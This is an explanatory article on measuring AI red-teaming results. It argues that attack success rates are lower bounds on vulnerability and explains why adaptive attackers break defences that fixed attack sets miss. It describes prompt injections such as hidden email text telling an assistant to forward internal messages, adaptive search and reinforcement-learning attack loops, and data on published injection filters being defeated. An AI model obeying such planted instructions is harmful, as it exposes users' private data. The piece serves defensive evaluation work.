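# Attack success rates as lower bounds: fixed automated attackers, adaptive attackers and human red teams

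## What is an attack success rate, and what kinds of attacker produce it?

Developers of AI systems look for weaknesses by attacking their own products before outsiders do. This is usually called red teaming, and developers usually report the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that produce text. A model that a developer has connected to tools, so that it can also send emails, edit files or operate a browser, is called an agent.

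Most published attack success rates are for one of two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do what its developer forbids. In a simple example, a pupil gets a finished answer from a homework tutor that is only allowed to give hints, by posing as a teacher who is checking the key. In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by planting instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model's release) gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the recipient's assistant to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. If the attack works, an assistant asked only to summarize the inbox also forwards the messages. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks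 mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, while injections threaten a particular user's private data, files or mail.

### The parts of a test

The *target* is the system under attack, meaning a model together with its settings, tools and safeguards. An attack success rate applies to that whole system. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection in 40 coding scenarios, a classifier (a program that screens requests) diverted most of the traffic to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded on 9.26% of attempts overall, but on none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore the rate for two models and a classifier combined. Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them lowered the rate to 2.05%, though strictly speaking that is the rate for a different target.

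A *goal* is the forbidden outcome that an attack tries to bring about, such as the forwarded messages above. A *probe* is one attack input, and a *probe set* is all the probes in a test. One goal can have many probes, since an attacker can word the same request in different ways.

Researchers often take attack goals from published suites. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving images, and a standard procedure for attacking a model and scoring its replies. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers prompt injection in four simulated settings (an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank), combining 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals into 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900.

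The *judge* decides whether an attack succeeded, and may be a person, a rule or another model. For each goal, AgentDojo uses a piece of code that inspects the simulated environment after the run and returns yes or no, for example on whether an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to using a model as judge, because an injection strong enough to take over the agent might also take over the judge. Jailbreaks can seldom be checked this way, because success usually depends on whether a piece of writing amounts to forbidden help, which a person or a trained classifier has to decide. For this reason, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion for real success, which testers generally cannot access directly while the test runs. The judge is an imperfect substitute for that criterion.

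The last element is the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources it has. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can compute how a small change in the input would shift the output, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs. Some black-box attackers also see the scores that the model assigns to possible next words, while others see only the finished text, as an ordinary customer does. Nasr and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker has a large amount of computing power, arguing that a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's lack of resources. Anthropic's coding test also gives the attacker ample resources, letting it train on the scenarios used in the test and make 200 attempts at each. A real attacker typically does not know the deployment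 in advance and runs a greater risk of detection with each further attempt.

### Successes over goals, successes over attempts

ASR has two common definitions, and they can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same data:

- ASR by goal = goals reached at least once ÷ goals tried
- ASR by attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

A test might make 10 attempts at each of 50 goals, for 500 attempts in all. If 30 attempts succeed, each at a different goal, the ASR is 6% by attempt (30/500) and 60% by goal (30/50), even though the attacks and the target are the same.

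Now suppose that every attempt on three of the goals succeeds, which accounts for all 30 successes, and that no attempt on the other 47 does. The ASR by attempt is still 6%, but the ASR by goal drops to 3/50, which is also 6%. In general, with *k* attempts per goal, the ASR by goal lies between the ASR by attempt and *k* times that rate, capped at 100%. Where it lies depends on how the successes are spread over the goals, so a reader who has only one of the two rates cannot work out the other.

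ASR@k is the goal-based rate for *k* attempts, meaning the share of goals reached at least once in those attempts. For instance, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports ASR@1, which uses the first output for each harmful behaviour, and ASR@8, which counts a success in any of eight outputs. A goal-based rate is incomplete without its *k* because further attempts can only add to the goals reached.

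Anthropic reports the success rate both by attempt and by scenario, counting a scenario as a success if at least one attempt in it succeeds. In the coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, across 31 of 40 scenarios (78%). In a companion test, where the agent operated a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%). Those two were in different scenarios, and there were only 14 scenarios, so the rate by scenario was 14%.

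Authors do not agree on which one the bare term means. In HarmBench it is the rate by attempt. For one harmful behaviour *y* and *N* probes, Mazeika and colleagues define

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where f(xᵢ) is the target's reply to probe xᵢ, and c equals 1 if the classifier finds the behaviour in that reply and 0 if it does not. Chouldechova and colleagues, on the other hand, consider the word "attack" in the name misleading, because the rates in the jailbreak literature reflect the share of goals. AgentDojo falls in between. Its denominator is the number of pairs of user task and attacker goal, so that the office suite, with 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, contributes 240 of the 629 cases. An ASR of 10% on AgentDojo therefore leaves open how many of the 27 forbidden outcomes the attacker ever brought about.

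### Four kinds of attacker

The attack success rate depends on who or what is attacking, even when the target, the goals and the way the rate is calculated are fixed. Attackers differ mainly in how much they adapt to the target.

A **static attack set** is a list of probes prepared before the test and sent unchanged, however the model responds. It takes little effort to run and is easy to repeat on the next model, but its probes can become outdated. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations of new defences for commonly reusing lists of prompts that worked on some earlier model when the lists were published. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, found that fixed templates such as encodings, ciphers and role-play framings had confirmed success rates of 0.2% or less against leading models, over roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Adaptive attackers can also produce the probes in a static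 set. The security firm Gray Swan ran public competitions in which people adapted their attacks to live models, then selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well from one model to another as a benchmark. Those attacks stay fixed when a tester runs the benchmark on a later model.

A **fixed automated attacker** is an attack program or model with a set method and budget, which nobody redesigns for each target. It can still react within a conversation. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and a Claude model writes that user's messages. The model can respond to a refusal in its next message, but the next target faces the same persona and tactics. *AgentRedBench* (2026) uses an attacker that rewrites its attempt after feedback from a judge, with up to five attempts in total. In a pilot, 15 scenarios went to a second or third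 attempt, and in 60% of them the attacker had changed both its cover story and the type of document that carried the attack. The paper explicitly does not claim that each retry finds a new kind of attack. Technique coverage measures variety separately, as the share of known kinds of attack that appear among an attacker's successes, so rewording the same kind of attack does not raise it.

An **adaptive automated attacker** changes its attacks in response to the target and its defences. Nasr and colleagues describe a common loop in which the attacker proposes candidate probes, scores them against the target, selects the better ones, updates how it generates proposals, and repeats. In their search-based version, a genetic algorithm keeps the promising candidates and a language model suggests mutations. In their reinforcement-learning version, the scores also change the attacking model's weights,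 so later proposals come from a different attacker than the early ones. A gradient-based version uses the target's internals, though they regard such methods as still unreliable for text. People are still involved, since the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to break each defence. *SIR* (2026) runs a smaller loop against agents that operate a computer. It composes an attack, plants it, runs the agent, and uses the outcome to compose the next attack, with 10 runs per task.

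The literature uses "adaptive" more loosely than this. AI4I applies the word to any attacker that rewrites its prompt after a refusal. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, is harder to classify. Anthropic describes it as an adaptive tool, and it learns from its targets in training. But in the coding test above, Gray Swan had trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the newest ones, so for those models it was a fixed attacker. The difference between fixed and adaptive attackers is a matter of degree. One way to place an attacker is to ask whether a hundred failures would change only its wording or its method as well.

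A **human red team** consists of people whom a developer employs or invites to find a system's failures by attacking it. Human attackers can adapt the most. They can abandon a whole line of attack, read up on a defence, or try something that no one had listed as a technique. Teams range from a handful of specialists to the more than 500 participants in Nasr and colleagues' online competition. Many use programs as well. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists "mixed methods" alongside manual and automated testing, for example when people write the first prompts and a model generates more from them.

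### From examples to percentages

Red teaming is much older than the attack success rate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) places its origins in warfare and religious settings hundreds of years ago. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming exercises for AI to explore what an actual attack might look like. The report left open whether such exercises could detect most serious vulnerabilities or whether there were too many places to attack.

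Early work on language models had only this exploratory purpose. The summary of Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes people probing a model by hand to find specific vulnerabilities and gather material for building safer systems. According to Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), the company asked crowdworkers at the time to use their own judgement about what to attack. Such work produces a collection of failures, and one good example is enough to justify a repair.

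The field moved towards numerical measures because people working by hand cannot cover the range of things a general-purpose model might do, and because developers want to repeat a test on every new version. In the usual process, as Anthropic describes it, experts set out a threat model and probe for it ad hoc, their practice becomes more standard, and a language model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations on their inputs. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI did much the same for its image generator DALL-E 3, using GPT-4 to write more prompts based on the red teamers' own and a classifier to check the outcomes. The result can be a static attack set, even if the people who wrote the original prompts were inventive. Academic researchers also wanted numbers so that they could rank attack methods, but Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in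 earlier papers, with so little overlap that the rankings could not be compared across papers.

Human testing still produces findings that an attack success rate doesn't capture. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic's one-paragraph account of the result describes each of 11 candidate breaks and how much help the testers needed from a second model.

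One harmful reply proves that the failure can happen, but a rate is an estimate, so interpreting it requires knowing what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Those figures are facts about the participants. The conclusion that the new treatment is better is an inference about other patients, and it depends on how the researchers chose the participants and what they counted.

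A low attack success rate is the hardest to interpret because it may reflect a resistant target, a weak attacker or both. In Anthropic's browser test, with its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 environments with 10 attempts at each. The same attacks had succeeded 29 times with the safeguards off, so the safeguards clearly blocked some of them. But the attacks came from earlier testing against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how the safeguards would fare against someone who designed an attack with them in mind. Sample size also limits what a clean result can show. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result can shift belief for a given testing budget, and finds current benchmarks adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic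 ones. If a better attacker could only have raised the rate, then the reported rate is at most a lower bound on the true vulnerability, and a lower bound of zero excludes no level of vulnerability.

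## When does a success rate set a lower bound on vulnerability?

A reported attack success rate measures how often one attacker succeeded in one test. Reading it as a lower bound means claiming that the system's true vulnerability is at least that high. This claim rests on an inequality, and both sides need a definition first.

### Defining what the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise jailbreak studies for reporting *estimates* calculated from data without properly defining the *estimand*, the statistical term for the quantity a researcher wants to know. Their definition starts with a threat model, which specifies a criterion for real success, a probability distribution over goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as access and resources. Testers must also choose how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result. The estimand is then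 the probability that the attacker reaches a goal drawn at random from the distribution.

A test uses a finite list of goals in place of the distribution, just as it uses a judge in place of the criterion, and the list can also be a poor substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a study by Chu and colleagues. They found that a model would have to clearly violate OpenAI's policy of the time to fulfil one of them, while seven were borderline and two were clearly permissible. A success rate on those ten requests is a poor estimate of how often a model breaks the policy, however carefully the testers count. In the framework, such a rate lacks *measurement validity*.

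Comparing two success rates also requires *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two quantities being estimated are worth comparing. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, a rival method that uses the model's gradients. For their own attack, they sampled 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that reply achieved the goal. For GCG, they generated only one reply to each request. An attack that works on only 1% of replies would produce at least one success in 392 replies about 98% of the time, so the two rates measure different things. A larger sample would have made each estimate more precise without making the two comparable.

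### Deriving the bound

Fix a target, a distribution of goals and a rule for counting successes. For any attacker *a*, let R(a) be the true rate, meaning the probability that *a* reaches a goal drawn from the distribution. The vulnerability V of the target is the highest such rate among all attackers that the threat model allows:

V = max R(a), over all allowed attackers *a*

(Strictly, V is a supremum, since there may be no single best attacker.) It follows at once that

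R(a) ≤ V for every allowed attacker *a*,

because no member of a set can exceed the set's maximum. The argument requires nothing of the attacker except that the threat model allows it. A clumsy attacker gives a valid bound too, though probably a low one.

An early formal version comes from research on image classifiers, where the attacker changes pixels slightly to make the classifier mislabel a picture. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the true adversarial risk by taking the worst permitted change to each image. Nobody can compute that exactly, so researchers run a particular attack and report the damage. Uesato and colleagues point out that this estimate is biased downwards, whereas an ordinary test score is an unbiased estimate of performance on new data, too high in some samples and too low in others.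 Running the attack on more images measures that attack more precisely but doesn't remove the bias.

They call the gap between the true risk and the measured one the model's *obscurity* to that attacker. This gap can be very large. A denoising filter used to defend image classifiers kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues brought that down to 0% with a stronger attack. The original evaluation was therefore nearly useless as a bound on the filter's vulnerability. For another defence, adversarial training, the stronger attack barely changed the original accuracy of 47%.

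V also depends on the threat model. Giving attackers more access, attempts or computing power adds to the set of allowed attackers, so V can rise but never fall. A lower bound set by a weak attacker therefore still holds when the threat model also allows stronger ones, since someone who has the model's parameters can attack without using them. But an attack that needs the parameters sets no lower bound on V when the only attackers are ordinary customers, who don't have them.

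### Combining attackers

Suppose a tester runs two attackers against the same 200 goals. Attacker A succeeds on 12 and attacker B on 30, including 8 on which both succeed. Together they succeed on 12 + 30 − 8 = 34 goals. The last column below gives the Wilson 95% interval, a standard range for a proportion that remains reliable when there are few successes.

| Attacker | Goals broken, of 200 | ASR by goal | 95% interval |
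|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| B | 30 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |
| A or B | 34 | 17% | 12.4% to 22.8% |

The combined figure is a legitimate bound because a person who tries A and then B is also an attacker. This combined attacker breaks every goal that either method breaks, so its success rate is at least as high as the better method's. It is higher whenever the weaker method breaks a goal that the stronger one misses, as A does here on four goals. In general, averaging the results of the best attacker for each goal gives a rate at least as high as any single attacker's average.

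A reader who knows only the separate rates, 6% and 15%, can work out that the combined rate lies between 15% and 21%, but can't calculate it exactly. Readers can combine results from different tests exactly only if testers publish which goals each attacker achieved.

The threat model must also allow the combined attacker. If A and B each make 100 attempts per goal, together they make up to 200, so the 17% would not be a valid bound under a limit of 100 attempts per goal.

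Research on image classifiers has adopted this way of counting. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks that work in different ways and counted an image as broken if any of them fooled the classifier. They tested more than 50 published models, and all but one were less accurate under attack than the original papers had reported. They present the set of attacks as a minimum test for new defences and say explicitly that it is not the ultimate attack.

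Even variants of one attack on a language model can succeed on noticeably different requests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's replies. PAIR comes with three templates that instruct the rewriting model. Of 100 HarmBench requests tried against Mistral-7B, 69% succeeded with the best template and 88% with at least one of the three. They also ran a second attack, which encodes the request, in 36 settings against Llama-3.1-8B. The average setting succeeded on under 3% of requests and the best on 17%, but 43% of requests succeeded under at least one setting.

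Some of that gain comes from making more attempts. When Maple and colleagues allowed only one round per template, the three templates together broke 48% of requests on Mistral-7B, while the best template alone broke 69% in three rounds. The number of attempts was roughly the same, so in this case giving the best template more rounds worked better than trying all three templates once. A fair comparison between a combination of attackers and a single attacker therefore gives both the same number of attempts.

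The mean success rate across attackers is a valid lower bound on vulnerability, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, but it can be much lower than the bound set by the most successful attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks against ten models. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B looked strongest, with a mean success rate of 9.13% and no successes for 15 of the attacks, yet one attack reached 82%.

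The more sophisticated attacker does not always have the higher success rate. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose attacker rewrites prompt injections after seeing which ones succeed. Against a few weak defences, this attacker did worse than the fixed injection from AgentDojo, because the researchers required each new injection to differ from the ones the attacker started from. Counting a case as broken if either attack works avoids guessing which is stronger.

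### What a published rate needs to inherit the bound

The inequality compares true rates. A published ASR is calculated from the successes counted in a test, and it can exceed V if the tester makes certain mistakes.

The attacker has to stay within every limit the threat model sets, including the number of attempts and what it knows about the deployment. How generous those limits should be is a matter of judgement. Nasr and colleagues accept a defence that relies on an attack needing an infeasible amount of computation, as encryption does, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

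The counted successes have to be real. A lenient judge may count false successes, which can push the rate above V, so that it is no longer a lower bound. Missing real successes only lowers the rate, so a strict judge makes the bound looser but leaves it valid.

A success rate sets a lower bound on vulnerability only for the system that was tested. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one fixed prompt injection had an ASR of 3.1% against the company's model Beam on a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo. After the company added a short policy telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool outputs, the rate fell to 0.3%. The 3.1% is therefore a lower bound only for Beam without the policy.

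The goals and tasks have to match too. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave open, from naming every detail of an action to telling the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed AgentDojo injection succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the most open-ended requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. A test made up mostly of open-ended requests could therefore produce a rate well above the true vulnerability of a product whose users spell out what they want.

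A success rate is a valid lower bound on vulnerability only if its counting rule is at least as strict as the one used to define vulnerability. Under ASR@k, one success in *k* attempts is enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter rule, under which every attempt must succeed, as a measure of whether an attack works reliably. If a single attempt succeeds half the time, five independent attempts give a success probability of 97% under the first rule and 3% under the second. A rate under the stricter rule is therefore a valid lower bound on vulnerability under the looser one, but a rate under the looser rule is not a valid lower bound on single-attempt vulnerability.

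Sampling error matters when the claim goes beyond the goals tested. If the 34 successes in the example are real, an allowed attacker reached 34 of those 200 goals, and that claim needs no interval. A claim about the wider population of goals is an inference, so the cautious figure is the low end of the interval, 12.4%. The interval assumes that the goals are an independent random sample. Near-duplicates make it too narrow, because ten wordings of one request hold little more information than one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests from a larger list after earlier researchers had removed duplicates and near-duplicates.

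Finally, a tester who tries many attackers and reports the best one has to choose it on one set of goals and score it on another. Suppose 20 attackers all have a true rate of 6%. On 200 goals each breaks 12 on average, but the luckiest of the 20 will typically break 18 or 19, for a reported rate of about 9%. If no allowed attacker can do better than 6%, the report overstates the best achievable rate by half. Running the chosen attacker on fresh goals removes this bias. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between *in-sample* rates and *transfer* rates, and list them as separate estimands. The combined figure for A and B needs no second set of goals, provided the tester picked the pair in advance and reports everything that both did. An attacker may also search for a new attack on each goal, as long as every attempt in the search counts towards the budget.

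### High rates and low rates

When these conditions hold, a high ASR is strong evidence of vulnerability. For example, an ASR whose interval starts at 12.4% is strong evidence against a claim that attackers can reach fewer than one goal in ten, and a later test with a weaker attacker does not change that. A low ASR tells us much less, because a lower bound near zero rules out almost nothing.

The top end of the interval limits only the success rate of the attack tested, so it is not an upper bound on vulnerability either. In Reflection AI's test, none of 949 injections succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.4%. That range applies only to the injection tested, a single template that poses as the user. Reflection AI states that 0.00% means no observed successes and does not imply a zero failure rate against other attacks.

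The company's own results show that the attacker matters. With the policy in place, the fixed injection succeeded against Beam in 0.3% of episodes on one benchmark and in none on the other. The company also hired Gray Swan to run its trained attacker, Shade, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Shade's individual injections seldom worked, but over repeated attempts it found a working attack in most scenarios. The two tests also used different scenarios and different software around the model, so the attacker may not account for the whole gap. Shade was trained on Claude models, and an injection attacker trained on Beam might well have found more working attacks.

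A low rate can also have causes unrelated to any defence. Nemotron 3 Ultra had an ASR of 1.2% on the first of Reflection AI's benchmarks. But even without an attack, it completed only 61% of user tasks on that benchmark and 22% on the second. Reflection AI attributes the low ASR partly to the model not acting at all. Ma and colleagues report that the fixed injection succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so every defence added to that model looked excellent.

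A low success rate can still be evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would have found the weaknesses if the model had them. If an attacker has broken many similar systems and then fails on a new one, that is some reason to think the new one is stronger. The strength of this evidence depends on the attacker's record and on whether the new system differs in a way that would defeat this attacker in particular. Caution is still warranted, because most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

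### Upper bounds by design

Testing alone cannot produce an upper bound, because no tester can run every allowed attacker. An upper bound needs an argument that covers them all. Cryptographers have long worked this way, typically defining security against every possible attacker within stated computational limits, as Nasr and colleagues explain.

Some such arguments exist for machine learning models, but mostly for small changes to an input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that vulnerability to changes within a fixed distance of the original input is at most one minus the model's robustness to such changes. The proof does not extend to jailbreaks or prompt injections, which go beyond that distance. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that one valid counterexample within the certified range contradicts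 a proven guarantee, whereas an average measured in a test gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

The best-known defence against prompt injection limits what an agent can do with untrusted text, so it doesn't depend on recognising attacks. The leading example is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no access to tools. A custom interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call. If a planted instruction in an email supplies an outside address, the interpreter can refuse to send private messages there because the address came from the email. This check doesn't depend on the email's wording, so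 it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The resulting bound is conditional because protection of this kind depends on correctly specified policies, as Ma and colleagues note, and on an interpreter that tracks information without gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, for instance when it skips an assignment because an account balance is high. CaMeL updates its labels only on the path the program takes, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals the secret. The approach also trusts the user by design, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks.

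Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof about it. The proof shows, roughly, that secret or untrusted data cannot influence the results that the labels are meant to protect unless the program contains an explicit exception that a reviewer can inspect. It does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs of an agent written in the language. These successes are compatible with the theorem, which covers information flows and does not guarantee that the benchmark will never record a forbidden outcome.

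These guarantees make agents less useful, though sources disagree about how much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but two direct tests found otherwise. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of five models it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on the banking tasks. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, so CaMeL's design may cause part of the loss.

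Some of the lost usefulness is harder to avoid. A user who asks an agent to carry out everything on an online to-do list wants it to take instructions from outside material, which these defences restrict. On many such requests, Progent and DRIFT, two of the systems that Ma and colleagues tested, permit only tools that read data. This blocks attacks that need to change something, but it also blocks any legitimate item on the list that needs the same tools. Preventing the agent from acting at all would lower the upper bound to zero, but would also make the agent useless.

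### Vulnerability and risk

Vulnerability measures what the best allowed attacker could do. Risk also depends on how often people attack and how much harm follows when they succeed. A simple way to write the expected harm over some period is

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × average harm per success.

A lower bound on V does not set a lower bound on this product. If nobody attacks the system, or if successful attacks have no real consequences, the expected harm is zero even when V is 100%. The share in the formula is also the success rate of real attackers, who may be much less capable than the tester. Suppose that one system has a proven vulnerability of at least 17% but only suggests recipes and attracts no attackers. Another pays invoices, and real attackers succeed against it only once in a thousand attempts. If they plant a million false invoices a month, the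 second system pays a thousand of them.

An upper bound on V would be more informative here. Real attackers who stay within the threat model and pursue the same goals cannot do better than V, so an upper bound on V also limits the share of their attempts that succeed. To bound harm, a developer would also need limits on the number of attempts and on the damage each success can do.

The choice of goals can bring a success rate closer to risk. Chouldechova and colleagues contrast goals taken from harmful requests that people actually make to a deployed system with lists that benchmark authors compile by rough rules of thumb. When the goals come from real requests, a higher rate for one type of harm means that the system more often complies with requests of that type in real use. When they come from a benchmark list, it may only mean that the requests for that type were written to be easier.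 Even a realistic list leaves the last term of the formula unmeasured, since judges typically score whether a reply is specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that research on such automated scores has not established that they measure harm anyone goes on to suffer.

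## Why does a fixed attacker miss what an adaptive one finds?

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a test of prompt injections against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model using some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks from the same suite. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which the red teamers had not used when writing them.

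The 11% was a valid but very loose lower bound on the agent's vulnerability. It was also misleading about progress, because this version of Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had. A tester who only reran those attacks would have seen a large improvement and missed the remaining weakness.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers had met this problem several years earlier. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting images that an attacker had altered. Nasr and colleagues cite that work to show that an attacker can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, broke a number of defences in 2018 that had looked strong against standard attacks. A common reason they had looked strong was that they scrambled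 the classifier's gradient, which standard attacks use to work out how to change each pixel to increase the error. Scrambling the gradient stops those attacks even if just as many images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who notices this can look for them another way.

Some designers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and others still broke thirteen such defences in 2020, as Ma and colleagues recount. A test described as adaptive can therefore still be weak, because designers may not try very hard to break their own defences.

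Images are easier to attack automatically than text because pixels can change by tiny amounts in a known direction. Once a person had adapted the program to the defence, a program using little compute could usually find a harmful change. Text changes in whole words, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues attribute the habit of reusing old prompts to this difference, because it makes automated attacks on text slow and compute-intensive. Defence designers who do run an automated attack often choose a generic one and give it little compute.

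### How the adaptive loop works

Scoring is perhaps the hardest step to design in the adaptive loop of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating. If the only scores are success and failure, and every early attempt fails, all the candidates get the same score and the search is little better than guessing.

In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a critic model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Another model received a sample of earlier attempts, with their ratings and the target's outputs, and wrote eight new candidates per round. To keep the search from settling on a single idea too early, the program sorted candidates by length and diversity and kept the best in each class. The attack could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

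In training, the reinforcement-learning attacker made five tries per session, each informed by the last, and ran 32 sessions for each test case. It also had the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the target immediately refused the attacker's first proposals, so a test that stopped there would have found almost nothing. Later in training, the attacker found a few proposals that partly worked and quickly refined them into a precise attack.

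The loop can also run on much less information. The attacker that Ma and colleagues built learns only about successes, but it tries each injection on several user requests that lead the agent to read the same planted text. The score of an injection *x* is a count over those cases:

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c, given x]

An injection that works on five requests ranks above one that works on a single request, so the search can build on partial successes. In each of only six rounds, a language model reads the five best attempts so far, guesses what kind of defence is in place, and writes one new injection.

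### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues released their results in October 2025 and published them at USENIX Security in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences and checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none exploited flaws in the scoring. The table covers the seven defences that can be added to any agent and that they tested on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. For the search attack, a scenario counts as broken if any of up to 800 queries succeeded.

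| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Classifier that flags injections | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
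| PromptGuard | Classifier that flags injections | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that flags injections | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a dummy task and compares its tool calls | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so its results could not distinguish between any of these systems. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model, and in the same percentage when PromptGuard was added.

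The eighth defence tested on AgentDojo, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist injections. Their paper reports an ASR of 2%. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the fixed template and 96% with the search. For the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 35% and 100%. The training therefore stopped most of the fixed attacks that succeeded against the ordinary model, but very few of the search attacks.

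Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack the other four defences. The attack succeeded on 98% of goals against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ, which trains models to separate instructions from data. The Data Sentinel result measures task accuracy instead of attack success rate. The attacker had to switch the model from one classification task to another, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

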